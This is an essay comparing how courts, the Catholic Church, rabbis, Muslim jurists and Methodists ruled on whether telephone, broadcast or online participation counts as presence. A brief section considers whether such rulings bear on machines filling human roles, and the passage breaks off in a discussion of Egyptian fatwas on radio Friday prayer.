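# Which roles require human presence: how religious and legal institutions ruled on new media, and what follows for AI

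## What does it mean for an act to require human presence?

Religious and legal institutions set conditions for the acts they recognise. One of the oldest is presence, which requires certain people to be in the same physical place when the act happens. A marriage may need two witnesses in the room, a communal prayer may need ten worshippers, and a trial may need a witness on the stand. Since the telegraph, courts, churches, rabbis and Muslim jurists have had to decide whether someone connected by wire, broadcast or network counts as present. They have reached different answers, even about the same device.

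Rulings on the telephone show most plainly that the need for presence depends on the act. In *Bhagwandas Goverdhandas Kedia Vs. M/S. Girdharilal Parshottamdas and Co* (1965), the Supreme Court of India treated traders who agree a sale by telephone as being "in a sense" in each other's presence, and applied the ordinary rule for people who bargain face to face. Cardinal Mauro Piacenza, then head of the Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican tribunal responsible for matters of confession, told L'Osservatore Romano (2020) that absolution given by telephone is probably invalid. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, in *Conclusion of Contracts by Modern Means of Communication* (1990), accepted the telephone for contracts in general but excluded marriage, because two witnesses must be present. In American federal civil trials, a witness needs the judge's permission to testify by telephone. Rule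 43(a) requires good cause, and it covers telephone as well as video, as Christopher Fobes notes in the *Lewis & Clark Law Review*.

These institutions agree about how the technology works. Piacenza objected that the penitent is not really present and that the line conveys only "electric vibrations that reproduce the human word" (translated by the National Catholic Reporter, 2020). The Indian judges considered the same electrical impulse and found that it "does not alter the nature of the conversation". Both views could be right, because they concern different kinds of act. A sale needs two people to agree on terms and to know that they have agreed, and a sacrament may need something more. Comparing the rulings therefore requires a few distinctions that the word "presence" tends to hide.

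### Terms for comparing the rulings

An act is valid if it takes effect and permitted if the rules allow it to be done that way, so a forbidden act can still be valid. Canon 124 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* makes validity depend on a qualified person, the elements that essentially make up the act, and any formalities that the law requires for validity. Under canon 10, a church law voids an act only where it does so expressly, so a priest can break many rules and still act validly. Piacenza's answer was about validity. In his view, the caller has probably not received absolution, however good the reason for calling. That can follow even if no canon mentions telephones, provided that presence is one of the essential elements, which is disputed. Rule 43(a) concerns permission, since the judge decides beforehand whether a particular witness may testify from elsewhere.

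A second distinction, between forming a group and joining it, comes from Jewish law. Certain prayers require a minyan, a quorum of ten adult Jews. In *Wired to the Kadosh Barukh Hu*, Rabbi Avram Reisner (2001) concluded that the ten must be in one place and cannot form a minyan over the internet. Once they have gathered, however, a person elsewhere who hears them online may respond and fulfil an obligation.

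Connections also differ in whether they transmit an act live or replay a recording of it. *The internet revolution and Jewish law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob, describes a 1989 opinion from the Reform movement on playing recorded services in a hospital. The rabbis allowed it but called it a stimulus to individual prayer, and did not claim that the patients were taking part in communal worship.

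Rule-makers have not always ranked live testimony above recorded testimony. When American rule-makers first admitted remote testimony in civil trials in 1996, they suggested that a deposition (testimony taken before trial) would often be better. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, Judge Sarah Vance (2026) sets out a working draft that leans toward remote testimony, on the grounds that jurors lose interest in depositions, the testimony may be out of date, and lawyers quarrel over which parts to play.

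Reisner preferred a two-way link with sound and picture for the distant worshipper, but he thought a one-way link, such as a radio broadcast, was enough for someone who only needs to hear and respond. He even allowed a mourner at home to recite the kaddish, a prayer of praise said for the dead, along with a congregation that could not hear the mourner. He compared the mourner to someone muttering softly among louder voices.

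The older Jewish sources that Reisner collects also treat hearing and seeing separately. A passer-by who hears the ram's horn from the street, and attends to it, has fulfilled the duty to hear it. A person standing outside the synagogue counts toward the quorum of ten if his face shows at the window. Two groups eating in one house join for grace if some people in each group can see the other.

The Fiqh Academy sorted media in a similar way. When people can neither see nor hear each other and write by telegraph, telex, fax or "computer screen", their contract is formed once the offer has reached one party and the acceptance has then reached the other. The Academy treated people on the telephone as present to one another. In 1990 a computer screen meant text, but the same screen can now carry a video call, with a face and a voice. Classifying media by what the parties can see and hear, rather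 than by device, avoids wrongly grouping video calls with telex and fax.

The last distinction concerns where the words come from. Transmission carries a person's live words, as in an ordinary call. Reproduction replays past words, as a tape does. Generation produces words that no person spoke, as when a synthetic voice reads out a program's own sentences. Piacenza blurs the first two in his remark about vibrations, since he thinks even a live call delivers only a copy.

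Reisner came close to the third in 2001. Jews traditionally bury texts that contain God's name, but many rabbis hold that one may erase the name from a computer screen, where it is only a passing image. A defender of the internet minyan might answer that a video image, unlike a name "generated wholly electronically", has something real at its source. Reisner replied that a name scanned from a printed page also has a real object behind it, and he doubted that this gave the computer file the protection due to the page.

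### Who has to be there

People take part in an act in different positions, and a presence rule can bind one position while leaving the others free.

| Position | Part in the act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | Does something that takes effect for another | A priest giving absolution |
| Recipient | Receives that effect | The penitent |
| Party | Takes on an obligation or status | A buyer, a bride, a groom |
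| Witness | Observes and attests, or testifies later | A witness to a marriage or at a trial |
| Member of a quorum | Helps make up a required number | One of the ten in a minyan |
| Judge | Weighs what others present and decides | A judge or a juror |

The Roman jurist Pomponius held that the woman had to be physically present for a marriage, but the man did not. In a passage of the Digest (the emperor Justinian's sixth-century compilation of legal writings) that the Ames Foundation reprints, he said that an absent man could marry by letter or messenger if the woman was led to his house. An absent woman could not marry this way, because the husband's house was "the domicile of the marriage". Medieval commentators explained the bride's procession to the house as evidence of marriage, since a woman who moved into a man's house had probably married him, whereas a man might visit his fiancée's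 house for many reasons.

Modern rules can be just as selective. The Academy's reason for excluding marriage concerned the witnesses and did not mention the bride and groom. The American committee is considering letting particular witnesses testify remotely while the judge, the jury and everyone else stay in the courtroom, but it opposes fully online trials. Reisner allows a distant mourner to recite the kaddish if someone in the room recites it too, but does not count the mourner toward the ten.

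### Absence before and after electricity

Long before the telephone, Roman law required presence for some contracts but not others. A sale rested on consent, so people who were apart could make one by messenger or letter, as a passage of the Digest translated in *The Civil Law* explains. But the jurist Ulpian wrote that no one mute, deaf or absent could make a stipulation, a formal promise made by spoken question and answer, "because the parties must understand one another reciprocally" (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932). An absent master could still benefit from a stipulation by having a slave who was present speak the words.

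Worshippers also used proxies, people authorised to act for others. Reisner reports Rabbi Saul Berman's argument that the synagogue service may have begun with delegations, in which priests from outlying towns stood in for their neighbours at the Temple in Jerusalem while those neighbours gathered at home to pray at the same hour. The Academy's resolution includes agency among the few exceptions to the rule that parties to a contract must attend together.

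The post brought a new difficulty, because the two sides learn of an agreement at different times. In the English case of *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), which the Indian court retells, some wool dealers offered wool by letter and sold it to someone else before the buyers' acceptance arrived. The judges held them to the first bargain from the moment the buyers posted their reply. If the sellers could wait for the acceptance, the judges reasoned, the buyers could wait for news that it had arrived, and so on without end. The Indian court called this an exception based on convenience, with little logic behind it. The media that followed each raised the question of whether to extend it:

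- 1840s: the public telegraph. Courts applied the postal rule to telegrams, since somebody else again carries the message.
- 1876: the telephone, which carries a live voice both ways.
- 1920s: broadcast radio, and television after it, which reach many people and let none of them answer.
- 1955: telex, a typed exchange between offices, on which the English Court of Appeal ruled in a case summarised by Australian Contract Law in *Entores v Miles Far East Corp*.
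- 1990: fax and text on a computer screen, which the Fiqh Academy grouped with the telegraph.
- 1996: the video link, admitted with the telephone to American civil trials.
- 2001: email, chat rooms and internet audio and video, all of which Reisner considered for the minyan.
- 2020: smartphones and streaming, the subject of Piacenza's interview during the pandemic.

The dates from 1955 on are those of rulings. The devices were usually some years older.

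### How each institution decides

The weight of a ruling depends on who issued it and how. The Catholic Church has a legislator and a code, and a new universal law normally takes force three months after the Vatican prints it in its official gazette. Piacenza made his statement in an interview, where he used the word "probable". It carries the authority of his office, but it is not legislation. Not all canon lawyers shared his view. *Confession by phone, Skype or emoji*, from Catholic News Agency, quotes Father Giorgio Giovanelli, a professor of canon law in Rome, who argued that "virtual presence is real" and thought that confession by telephone could take place if the pope gave permission.

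Rabbis answer questions of Jewish law in responsa, written opinions based on precedent and argument. Reisner wrote his for the law committee of the Conservative movement, which approved it by eighteen votes to two with one abstention. The committee's approval is guidance, though, and each rabbi remains the authority for his or her own community. CCAR, the association of American Reform rabbis, also drew on Reisner's responsum when asked about virtual presence.

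The Islamic counterpart is the fatwa, which may come from one scholar or from a council. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2024) describes itself as the primary reference in jurisprudence for the member states of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation. Its resolutions reach ordinary believers through much shorter answers. One of these, Islamweb's *Marriage contract over the telephone*, relies on the Academy's 1990 resolution but gives a slightly different reason. The Academy made the presence of witnesses a condition of validity, while Islamweb says that witnessing cannot be done accurately by telephone, a problem that better video might one day solve.

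Courts rule on the dispute in front of them, which often settles less than a later reader would like. In the Indian case, the question was which city's court could hear a claim over a consignment of cotton seed cake, which the parties had discussed by telephone between Ahmedabad and Khamgaon in 1959. Nobody doubted that a telephone call could make a contract. Two judges chose Ahmedabad, where the buyer heard the acceptance, but the third, Justice Hidayatullah, chose Khamgaon, where the seller spoke it. He relied on an 1872 statute under which an acceptance binds the person who made the offer once it is on its way and can't be recalled, which for speech is as soon as the words are spoken. The majority answered that the drafters had never imagined the telephone and so could not have made a rule for it. Hidayatullah thought that if the wording was out of date, the remedy was to amend it.

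Legislators and rule-makers can do that, and can set different terms for different proceedings. In May 2026, the American civil rules committee was still studying whether to drop the "compelling circumstances" requirement from Rule 43(a). For criminal trials, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to send Congress a proposal for two-way video testimony, even though the drafters had limited the proposal to cases where a deposition would be admissible.

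### Distance and substitution

Nearly everything above concerns where a human being is. Whether the role needs a human being at all is a separate question, and the two can have opposite answers. In the Catholic News Agency article, one speaker describes the norm of hearing confessions in a church as flexible but the need for a validly ordained priest as fixed. In the Roman stipulation, by contrast, the absent master could not take part from a distance but could put someone else in his place. That substitute was a human being who could hear, understand and reply, so the example shows that the two questions are separate but not that a machine could have filled the role.

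A ruling that lets people take part from a distance therefore does not by itself let a machine take part. The Indian judges accepted the telephone because each party could hear the other's voice, and they had no occasion to consider a call in which one of the voices was not a person's. A ruling that requires people to be in the same place does not by itself exclude a machine either. A robot can stand in the same room as nine worshippers, and if it does not count as the tenth, the reason is that it is a machine.

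The reasons behind a presence rule carry over to AI better than the rule itself, but they have different implications. If a telephone witness is unacceptable because the line is unreliable, there is an argument for accepting a machine with excellent sensors. Reisner's deeper reason for wanting the ten together was that a voice or a face cannot replace "a hand on a shoulder", and anyone applying that to a robot would have to say whether its hand comforts as a person's does. Ulpian excluded the absent because the parties must understand one another, and a machine would have to meet that requirement whether it was in the room or taking part remotely.

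## Can a priest forgive sins by letter, telephone or video?

In Catholic confession, or the sacrament of penance, the penitent is sorry for sins (contrition), tells them to a priest (confession) and agrees to make some amends (satisfaction). The priest judges what he has heard and, if he decides to forgive, says aloud "I absolve you from your sins". According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Absolution*, the Council of Trent, the sixteenth-century assembly that defined much Catholic doctrine, taught that the sacrament's force lies mainly in those words. Confession uses no water, bread or wine. That may be why Catholics who would never think of baptising a child over the internet do wonder whether they can confess there, as the website Canon Law Made Easy observes.

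The rules are much more flexible for the penitent than for the priest. Penitents must normally name every grave sin by kind and number, but Adoremus' *From Contrition to Absolution* (2025), a survey by the American theologian Aaron Sanders, lists many exceptions. For example, a dying man who cannot speak may show that he wants to confess, and bystanders may report this if the priest missed it. The priest must speak the absolution even in the worst emergency. The penitent does not have to hear it, because the words are meant to move God and not the penitent. John Paul II's *Misericordia Dei* (2002) called the link between the priest's judgment and the telling of sins essential, except where telling them is impossible, and left local pastors no discretion to waive it.

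### From the letter to the telephone

Until the end of the sixteenth century, many theologians thought a priest could absolve a distant person by letter or messenger. On 20 June 1602 the Holy Office, the Vatican department in charge of doctrine, published Pope Clement VIII's condemnation of that view. According to *Denzinger EN 1980*, part of a standard collection of Catholic doctrinal texts, he called it "false, rash, and scandalous" to claim that one may lawfully confess by letter or messenger to an absent priest and receive absolution from that same absent priest. He forbade anyone to teach this claim, practise it or defend it even as probable.

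The "and" could mean that the pope had condemned only the combination, so that either confession or absolution could still take place at a distance if the other took place in person. In 1605 Rome rejected a reading of this kind by the Jesuit theologian Francisco Suárez and held that the decree covered confession and absolution separately. It also barred arguments from the case of a dying man who gives signs of repentance before the priest arrives and is absolved based on other people's reports.

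Schieler (1905), in *Theory and Practice of the Confessional*, a manual for priests, concluded that a priest cannot absolve a penitent who confessed in person but has since left. A penitent also cannot send a list of sins by letter and come in only for the absolution. But a penitent with a good reason may come in and confess in general terms to the sins in the letter, and the absolution is valid if the priest still remembers the details.

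The 1602 decree did not settle whether a priest can absolve by telephone. Its wording concerns what is lawful, though later writers also considered absolution by letter invalid. Adoremus quotes one of them, Dominic Prümmer, as saying that even a written absolution handed to the penitent is invalid. In that case the priest and penitent are together, so the fault is that the priest has not spoken, which is not a problem on the telephone.

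In 1884 someone asked the Apostolic Penitentiary whether a priest could absolve by telephone in a case of extreme necessity. On 1 July it replied "Nihil est respondendum", roughly "no answer is to be given". Adoremus takes the exchange from a manual by the Jesuit Felix Capello. In a 2011 blog post, WDTPRS's *QUAERITUR*, the American priest John Zuhlsdorf adds that the Penitentiary left the question to the Holy Office. Capello's version of the reply mentions no other office, and Zuhlsdorf was still looking for a later ruling that he thought existed.

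The question arose again during the pandemic. On 15 March 2020, Bishop Reinhold Nann of Caravelí, Peru, gave his priests permission to hear confessions by telephone. Four days later the Apostolic Penitentiary issued emergency guidance, *I am with you always* (2020), which did not mention telephones. Nann withdrew his permission the next day because of that omission. Canon Law Made Easy argues that he never had the power to give it, since canon 841 lets only the Church's supreme authority set the requirements for a valid sacrament.

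Silence in an emergency note is weak evidence of a prohibition, but Cardinal Piacenza, who had signed the note, addressed the telephone directly that December. *Cardinal upholds 'probable invalidity' of confession by phone* (Glatz, 2020) reports that he called confession by phone probably invalid and spoke of confirming that position, as if the Penitentiary already held it. The office had declined to answer the question 136 years earlier.

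### Does a familiar voice make someone present?

In the meantime, the question was left to manuals for priests, which required moral presence between priest and penitent. Adoremus, following the Jesuit Eduardo Regatillo, defines this as the range within which people can and usually do talk, if loudly. Most writers put the limit at about twenty paces, though for a crowd it might stretch to fifty or a hundred if those at the back formed one body with those in front, as soldiers in formation do. Schieler sides with the theologians who denied that seeing the penitent was enough, because one can see a person much too far away to talk to.

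Some manual writers thought the telephone created moral presence because each person can recognise the other's voice, but others disagreed. *The Casuist*, an American collection of cases from 1906 that Canon Law Made Easy quotes at length, argued that a call, like a letter, only lets absent people communicate, and that nobody thinks a letter makes its writer present. It added that "all theologians" agreed, which overstated the agreement. Decades later, Regatillo still held that some of these methods were not certainly invalid, although most writers had by then ruled out the telegraph, radio and television.

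Recognising a voice is a weak basis for claiming presence, because the grille in a confessional often hides who the penitent is, and a priest can absolve a complete stranger through it. A better argument starts from the definition of moral presence. People on the telephone are morally present to each other if that means being able to converse, but not if it means being near enough to converse unaided. Before the telephone, people who could converse were almost always near enough to do so unaided, so the older writers had little reason to choose between the two definitions.

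A speaking tube carries the voice through a pipe between rooms without electricity, so the speaker's own sound waves reach the listener. Adoremus reports that the manuals considered absolution more likely to be valid through a speaking tube than by telephone, but still doubted whether people far enough apart to need a tube were morally present. Distance evidently mattered to those writers even when the voice wasn't transmitted electrically.

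The cases show where they drew the line. The Catholic Herald adds some modern cases in a column answering a joke about an app that would grant absolution.

| Case | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A grille hides the penitent | Valid, and the ordinary arrangement | Adoremus |
| The penitent has left the confessional and is lost in a crowd close by | Valid | Schieler |
| The priest stands at a sickroom door for fear of infection | Valid | Schieler |
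| A penitent who cannot speak hands sins in writing to a priest in the room | Valid | Catholic Herald |
| The priest uses a microphone for someone hard of hearing | Allowed | Catholic Herald |
| The priest shouts down a hole or shaft | Valid if reasonably near | Catholic Herald |
| The priest sees someone far off fall into water | Absolve conditionally | Schieler |
| Speaking tube | Doubtful | Adoremus |
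| Telephone | Probably invalid | Glatz |

### Testing the reasons

Father Thomas Weinandy, a member of the Vatican's International Theological Commission, gives the most ambitious reason. He told Catholic News Agency that the sacraments flow from the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God took a human body, so the person giving a sacrament and the person receiving it must be bodily together. Even perfect video would not meet this requirement, because the two people would still be physically apart. But the argument has trouble with cases that the Church already accepts. A man at the bottom of a shaft can hear the priest shout, but he can't touch him and perhaps can't see him. A reader of Zuhlsdorf's blog also pointed out that Catholics can sometimes marry by proxy, and marriage is a sacrament too. Weinandy says the bodily side of marriage is the couple's sexual union, which answers the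 objection about marriage but doesn't explain the shaft case. To cover that case, "bodily" has to mean being in the same surroundings, and the argument then needs a further reason why a shared place matters when the two people can barely perceive each other.

Piacenza's other reason was that a telephone only reproduces the priest's words. WDTPRS extends this argument by calling a telephone absolution a more sophisticated kind of writing, because the equipment turns the voice into a signal and rebuilds a likeness of it elsewhere. By this reasoning even perfect video would fail, but so would a loudspeaker, and the Penitentiary recommended amplification for priests absolving patients from the entrance to a hospital ward. Zuhlsdorf replies that a microphone serves people who are actually there. That distinction is fair, but it replaces the argument about sound with one about where people are.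 The argument about sound is weaker still if the penitent does not need to hear the words, because the quality of the copy would then not affect whether the absolution is valid.

Secrecy is the objection to remote confession that better technology could remove. A priest may never reveal what he hears in confession, a duty known as the seal. The American bishops' conference cited the seal in a memo of 27 March 2020 advising bishops against confession by telephone. *Confession by Zoom?* (McElwee, 2020) quotes the theologian Liam Bergin's reply that European governments were holding cabinet meetings by video, and that a link safe enough for those meetings might be safe enough for confession. The risk of being overheard does not usually rule out absolution anyway. Adoremus lists danger to the seal among the grounds for confessing in general terms, after which the priest may still absolve, so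 a caller who doubts the line could confess that way too.

The argument from practice is that the Church has never absolved people at a distance. Schieler found no clear case in antiquity of a priest absolving an absent person, even though theologians before 1602 had defended the idea. Canon Law Made Easy adds that missionaries have long worked in places with telephones and few priests, and that Rome would surely have approved confession by telephone by now if it were possible. This argument is weaker because someone asked the Penitentiary in 1884 about the case where approval was most tempting, and it chose not to say no. Past practice is a good reason for caution about a sacrament, but it cannot show which feature of that practice was essential, because for most of the Church's history a priest whose voice could reach the penitent was also nearby.

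A call over a perfect connection would also meet the requirement that John Paul II stressed, because the caller could name every sin and the priest could ask questions and reach a judgment, probably more easily than through a sickroom door. The remaining objection is that the priest and penitent must be in the same place, a demand the theologians base on the Incarnation and tradition.

### The dying caller

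The case for confession by telephone is strongest for people whom no priest can reach. In spring 2020, hospitals isolated coronavirus patients, and some barred all visitors, including priests. Remote villages may also seldom see a priest. In *Confession by telephone?*, Doyle answers no to a reader in Nigeria who asked whether people in such villages could confess by telephone.

Supporters can point out that neither the canons on penance nor the official rite mentions confession by telephone. Canon Law Made Easy concedes this, though it opposes the practice. George Worgul, a theologian at Duquesne University, told McElwee that the Church had simply not updated rules older than the technology. Judith Kubicki of Fordham University doubted that anyone had studied the question seriously enough to give an official answer.

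A priest can act without settling the dispute by giving conditional absolution. If he doubts whether a penitent meets some requirement, he can absolve on condition that they do, for example "if you are alive" or "if you are present". He may say the condition or only think it, but it must concern the present or the past. The absolution takes effect at once if the condition is true; otherwise he has conferred nothing and has not abused the sacrament. Schieler allows this when the doubt is reasonable and delay would put the penitent in real spiritual danger, and he includes doubt about moral presence. According to WDTPRS, older moralists considered it for dying people whom a priest could not reach in time.

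Piacenza's "probable" seems to leave room for this, since an absolution that is only probably invalid might be valid. But a priest who sees a man fall into a river is unsure how far away the man is, while a priest on the telephone may know that the caller is forty miles off and doubt whether a call can count as presence. *The Casuist* said that it certainly could not, and that no necessity could make up for this. On that view, the condition "if you are present" is false and there is no point in trying. Someone who thinks the question is open will find it hard to refuse a dying caller. One bishop told Bergin that in extreme circumstances he would hear the confession and absolve.

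Defenders of the rule reply that the Church already has two remedies. One is general absolution, in which a priest absolves a group without hearing individual confessions. It requires imminent danger of death or another grave necessity, and each person must intend to confess their grave sins individually later. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Assoluzione generale i criteri che oggi mancano* describes Vatican texts from 1915 and 1939 on its use for soldiers going into battle, and a 1944 instruction that extended it to other urgent needs. The Penitentiary's 2020 note applied it to hospital wards. The Diocese of Parma (2020) arranged it for patients and carers in its Covid wards on 6 April, and Glatz's *Vatican says general absolution still permissible during pandemic* (2021) reports that the permission still stood a year later. But general absolution still requires a priest nearby, so it does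 not help a village without one.

The other remedy needs no priest at the time. A person who is sorry out of love for God, and firmly resolves to confess as soon as possible, receives forgiveness even of mortal sins. Catholics call this sorrow perfect contrition. The Penitentiary recalled the teaching in its note, and Pope Francis repeated it in a livestreamed Mass the next day, telling people who could not find a priest to speak to God directly. Perfect contrition is a stricter requirement than that of confession, where sorrow from fear of hell is enough. A frightened patient who manages only that kind of sorrow still needs absolution, so the ban on giving it by telephone matters most for such a patient.

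Worgul advised people in an emergency to call a priest, and to go to confession afterwards if they felt obliged to. The Penitentiary would have the same people pray, and confess when a priest is available. In both cases the penitent may later confess in person, but Worgul and the Penitentiary disagree about whether a priest can forgive sins during the call.

Spiritual advice at a distance has caused no such dispute. Father James Bradley, a canon lawyer who opposed confession by telephone, praised online teaching and formation in the same interview with Catholic News Agency. A reader of Zuhlsdorf's blog recalled asking her spiritual director to hear her confession during a telephone call in 1980. He refused, saying that sacraments had to be done in person, though he had been willing to counsel her by telephone. Advice works when the listener hears and understands it, so a good connection is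 enough. Absolution is different because, according to the manuals, it can take effect even when the penitent hears nothing.

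## Does following a service on radio, television or a stream count as taking part?

A priest and penitent on the telephone can answer each other, but the leader of a broadcast service usually cannot see or hear the people at home, and the service goes ahead whether or not anyone tunes in. The Mass or prayer in the building is valid either way. Religious authorities have had to decide whether the person at home has joined it, and their answers depend on the act. The Catholic Church holds that people cannot join a Mass by broadcast but can receive a papal blessing that way. British Methodists have moved from a proposed ban on online communion to provisional approval. Almost all Muslim jurists reject Friday prayer by broadcast, although one Moroccan scholar wrote a book defending it.

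### The Mass and the pope's blessing

Catholics have a duty to attend Mass on Sundays and other holy days. Pius XII (1957), in *Miranda Prorsus*, a letter to bishops on cinema, radio and television, held that watching Mass on television is not the same as the actual presence the duty requires. He still commended such broadcasts to people who could not attend, because they could strengthen faith and fervour. He saw that television might seem different from earlier media, because viewers see and hear a distant event as it happens and may feel drawn "to take an active part" in it. He did not count that feeling as attendance. People who are too ill to attend are excused by their illness, whether or not they watch the broadcast.

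Eighteen years earlier, the same pope had allowed more by radio. When a pope blesses "the city and the world" at Christmas and Easter, those who receive the blessing can gain a plenary indulgence. In Catholic teaching, this removes all the punishment people still owe for sins God has forgiven. Early reports of the 1939 decree conflicted, including two in New Zealand newspapers on the same day. The Evening Post's *Papal Blessings by Radio* (1939) reported that radio listeners would gain the indulgence on the same terms as people in the pope's presence, while the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Papal Decree* (1939) reported that only those present would gain it. The first version is probably right, since TIME later reported that Pius XII had extended the privilege to radio listeners in 1939 and to television audiences after that. TIME was covering a further decree, which let Catholics receive the indulgence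 by radio or television from their own bishop when he gives the blessing on the pope's behalf.

Under the *Manual of Indulgences* (Apostolic Penitentiary, 1999), a person who cannot reasonably be there gains the indulgence by following the blessing devoutly "as it is broadcast live by television or radio", so a recording would not count. Catholics can also gain a plenary indulgence by joining in when the pope leads the rosary or the Way of the Cross (a devotion on the death of Jesus) on a live broadcast, and for these the manual does not require that they be unable to attend. Other indulgences do require presence. A cardinal may grant a partial indulgence only to people who are with him, and anyone seeking the plenary indulgence for a parish mission, a series of special sermons, must attend its closing ceremony.

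The rule that separates the blessing from the Mass has to be inferred from these texts. An indulgence is a benefit that the Church grants on its own authority, so the Church can set the conditions, and it has set different ones for different indulgences. The Mass is a sacrament, and in Catholic teaching the essentials of the sacraments come from Christ and the Church cannot change them. In *The Church and Internet* (2002), the Pontifical Council for Social Communications drew the same distinction. It welcomed the internet for teaching, news, administration and some kinds of counselling and spiritual direction, but declared that "there are no sacraments on the Internet" and that virtual reality cannot replace Christ's presence in the bread and wine or worship in a "flesh-and-blood human community".

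The Sunday duty requires people to be present at a particular event. One might object that the duty is a law, not itself a sacrament, so a legislator could presumably accept viewing in place of attendance. But although the Church can excuse people from going, excusing them does not make them present.

The Penitentiary, which also administers indulgences, accepts that a pope's blessing takes effect over the radio. This bears on the dispute about confession, because Cardinal Piacenza's complaint that a telephone only reproduces the priest's words would apply equally to the pope's. His complaint must therefore depend on something special about sacraments rather than on electrical speech in general. The broadcast blessing relies on sacraments too, since a listener must also go to confession, receive Communion and pray for the pope's intentions, normally within several days, to gain the plenary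 indulgence. Where confession or Communion is very hard to reach, a bishop may waive both for people who are sorry for their sins and intend to receive the two sacraments as soon as they can.

### British Methodists and online communion

In online communion, a minister leads the prayers over a link while people elsewhere eat and drink their own bread and wine or juice. The British Methodist debate began with a minister, Tim Ross, who planned in 2010 to hold a communion service on Twitter by posting a series of prayers (Christian Today, *Twitter Communions*). One of the Methodist districts then asked whether the church's rules allowed such a service (Susanna Wesley Foundation, 2026). In 2011 the Methodist Conference, the church's governing body, referred the question to its Faith and Order Committee, whose brief was communion with "dispersed communities via live, interactive media" (Methodist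 Church, 2018).

In 2015 the committee said that ministers should not offer communion over social media, because doing so would "compromise the integrity of the sacrament". Bex Lewis, a researcher in digital theology, told Christian Today that she could not see how this differed from radio, since stations had broadcast communion services for years and encouraged listeners to take part at home. Another critic warned that ministers were becoming scarce and that the church would need some flexibility to meet people's needs. Lewis's comparison makes it harder to tolerate radio while objecting to a medium that lets the congregation reply, but it does not prove that online communion is valid, since the radio services might also have been a mistake. The Conference accepted the report only as an interim one and asked for a fuller one by 2018.

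After the pandemic closed churches, the Methodist Conference asked for more work on online communion. The Methodist Church's *Holy Communion and Online Worship* (2021) recommended a "period of discernment" in which Methodists could experience online communion before deciding about it. The trial began on 1 September 2021 and was initially due to end on 31 August 2024. Only presbyters (ordained ministers) and others already authorised to lead communion could preside, but some or all of the worshippers could join electronically. Premier Christian News reported that the service also had to be a "synchronous act", not a recording. The trial therefore required an authorised leader and worshippers taking part at the same time, but they did not all have to be in the same place.

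The Methodist Church's *Conference votes for more research on online church and online communion* (2024) reports that the Conference extended the trial to 2026 and asked for a separate study of churches that meet mainly online. By June 2026 the Conference had three options, and a scrutiny committee assessed their practical consequences in the Methodist Church's *Daily Record No 5* (2026). The first two might both require talks with other denominations. The second would also have required churches to apply for approval, and the committee disliked the paperwork. The third would have prevented online communities from becoming churches. The practice had by then gone on for five years, and the committee expected this option to cause pastoral and possibly disciplinary trouble.

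The Conference chose general permission, but the decision has not yet taken effect. Under the terms in the Methodist Church's *Online Celebrations of Holy Communion and Predominantly Online Churches* (2026), dated 1 July, the synods (regional meetings) have a year to give their views, and the 2027 Conference will confirm or vary the decision. The trial continues until then. The Methodist Church (2026) order paper for 30 June included a proposal to study "questions of conscience" about presiding online, which suggests that the Conference expected some ministers to object.

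Mark Rowland, the secretary of the Faith and Order Committee, defended the decision by arguing that people now do so much online that they should be able to worship there too. That is a good reason to want online communion, but it does not answer the committee's 2015 objection. Whether communion can take place online depends on what communion is, and people who think it requires one shared table will not change their minds because they do many other things online.

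### Al-Ghumari's case for the radio

On Fridays at noon, Muslim men who can attend must pray together. An imam gives a sermon, usually in two parts, and then leads two cycles of prayer in place of the usual four. Women, children and the sick are exempt and may pray the ordinary noon prayer instead.

Ahmad al-Ghumari, a scholar from Tangier who died in 1960, argued that a man could fulfil the duty of Friday prayer at home by following the service on the radio. *Pelaksanaan Salat Jumat di Rumah Mengikuti Siaran Radio* (Abdul Wahid, 2020) sets out his argument in detail. The argument starts from Qur'an 62:9, which tells believers to hasten to the remembrance of God and leave their trade when they hear the Friday call. Most scholars take "remembrance" to mean the prayer, but al-Ghumari took it to mean the sermon.

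Some of his evidence comes from the verse's wording. The verse has just mentioned the prayer, so "hasten to it" would have been more natural if God had meant the prayer again. The call to prayer sounds every day, but the Qur'an tells people to hasten only on Friday, and the sermon sets Friday apart. In a hadith (a report of the Prophet's words), angels at the mosque door record who arrives. When the imam comes out, they close their books and listen to "the remembrance", which must be the sermon.

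Al-Ghumari also addressed an apparent conflict between the word "hasten" and another hadith, which tells worshippers to walk calmly to prayer and not to hurry. He replied that a latecomer can make up a missed part of the prayer but not of the sermon, so only the sermon is worth hurrying for. He added that the sermon originally came after the Friday prayer. When a trading caravan arrived and the congregation walked out, leaving the Prophet standing, the Prophet moved the sermon before the prayer so that people could not pray and then skip it.

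If the sermon is the real purpose of Friday worship, a man who hears it on the radio has received what he was supposed to. Al-Ghumari compared him to someone in the front row beside the pulpit, since he can turn up the volume. He admitted that the listener loses other things, including the merit of walking to the mosque and waiting there, the company of other Muslims and the handshakes. But he counted these as extra virtues, which people also miss when they skip any other communal prayer.

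He set three conditions:

- The listener must pray at the same time as the imam, and within the proper time for the prayer.
- The listener's town or country must lie behind the imam's, because an imam has to stand in front of those who follow him.
- At least one other person must stand in the row with the listener, because a congregation needs two people.

Together, the first two conditions limit how far away a household can be and still follow a broadcast prayer. Muslims pray facing Mecca, so a worshipper is "behind" the imam when the imam is between the worshipper and Mecca. A household in Tangier is therefore behind an imam in Cairo. But noon comes about two and a half hours later in Tangier than in Cairo, so the household would normally be praying before the prayer time had begun in Tangier.

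The argument about the sermon does not by itself justify the prayer that follows, because al-Ghumari agreed that the Friday prayer must be congregational. To justify the prayer, he relied on the lack of evidence against his view. The legal schools variously require a mosque, a minimum number of worshippers (some say forty) or a single Friday service in each town, but he found no support for these requirements in the Qur'an or the hadith. The Prophet's companions had sometimes held the Friday prayer in houses or on open ground. His opponents could concede all of this, because their main objection was that people in different places are not a congregation.

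### One place and connected rows

Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, a mufti of Egypt (a senior jurist who issues fatwas), was one of the first to reject prayer by radio. He held that it failed the conditions of all four Sunni schools of law. He had taught al-Ghumari for two years, and al-Ghumari's brother Abdullah answered him in the preface to the book. Later Egyptian muftis agreed with al-Muti'i. Muhammad Khater ruled in 1976 that the imam must be among the worshippers, and that people who had relied on a broadcast must pray the noon prayer instead. Hassanein Makhlouf ruled the same way for a village with no imam or preacher of its own, though such a village has perhaps the best reason to use the radio.

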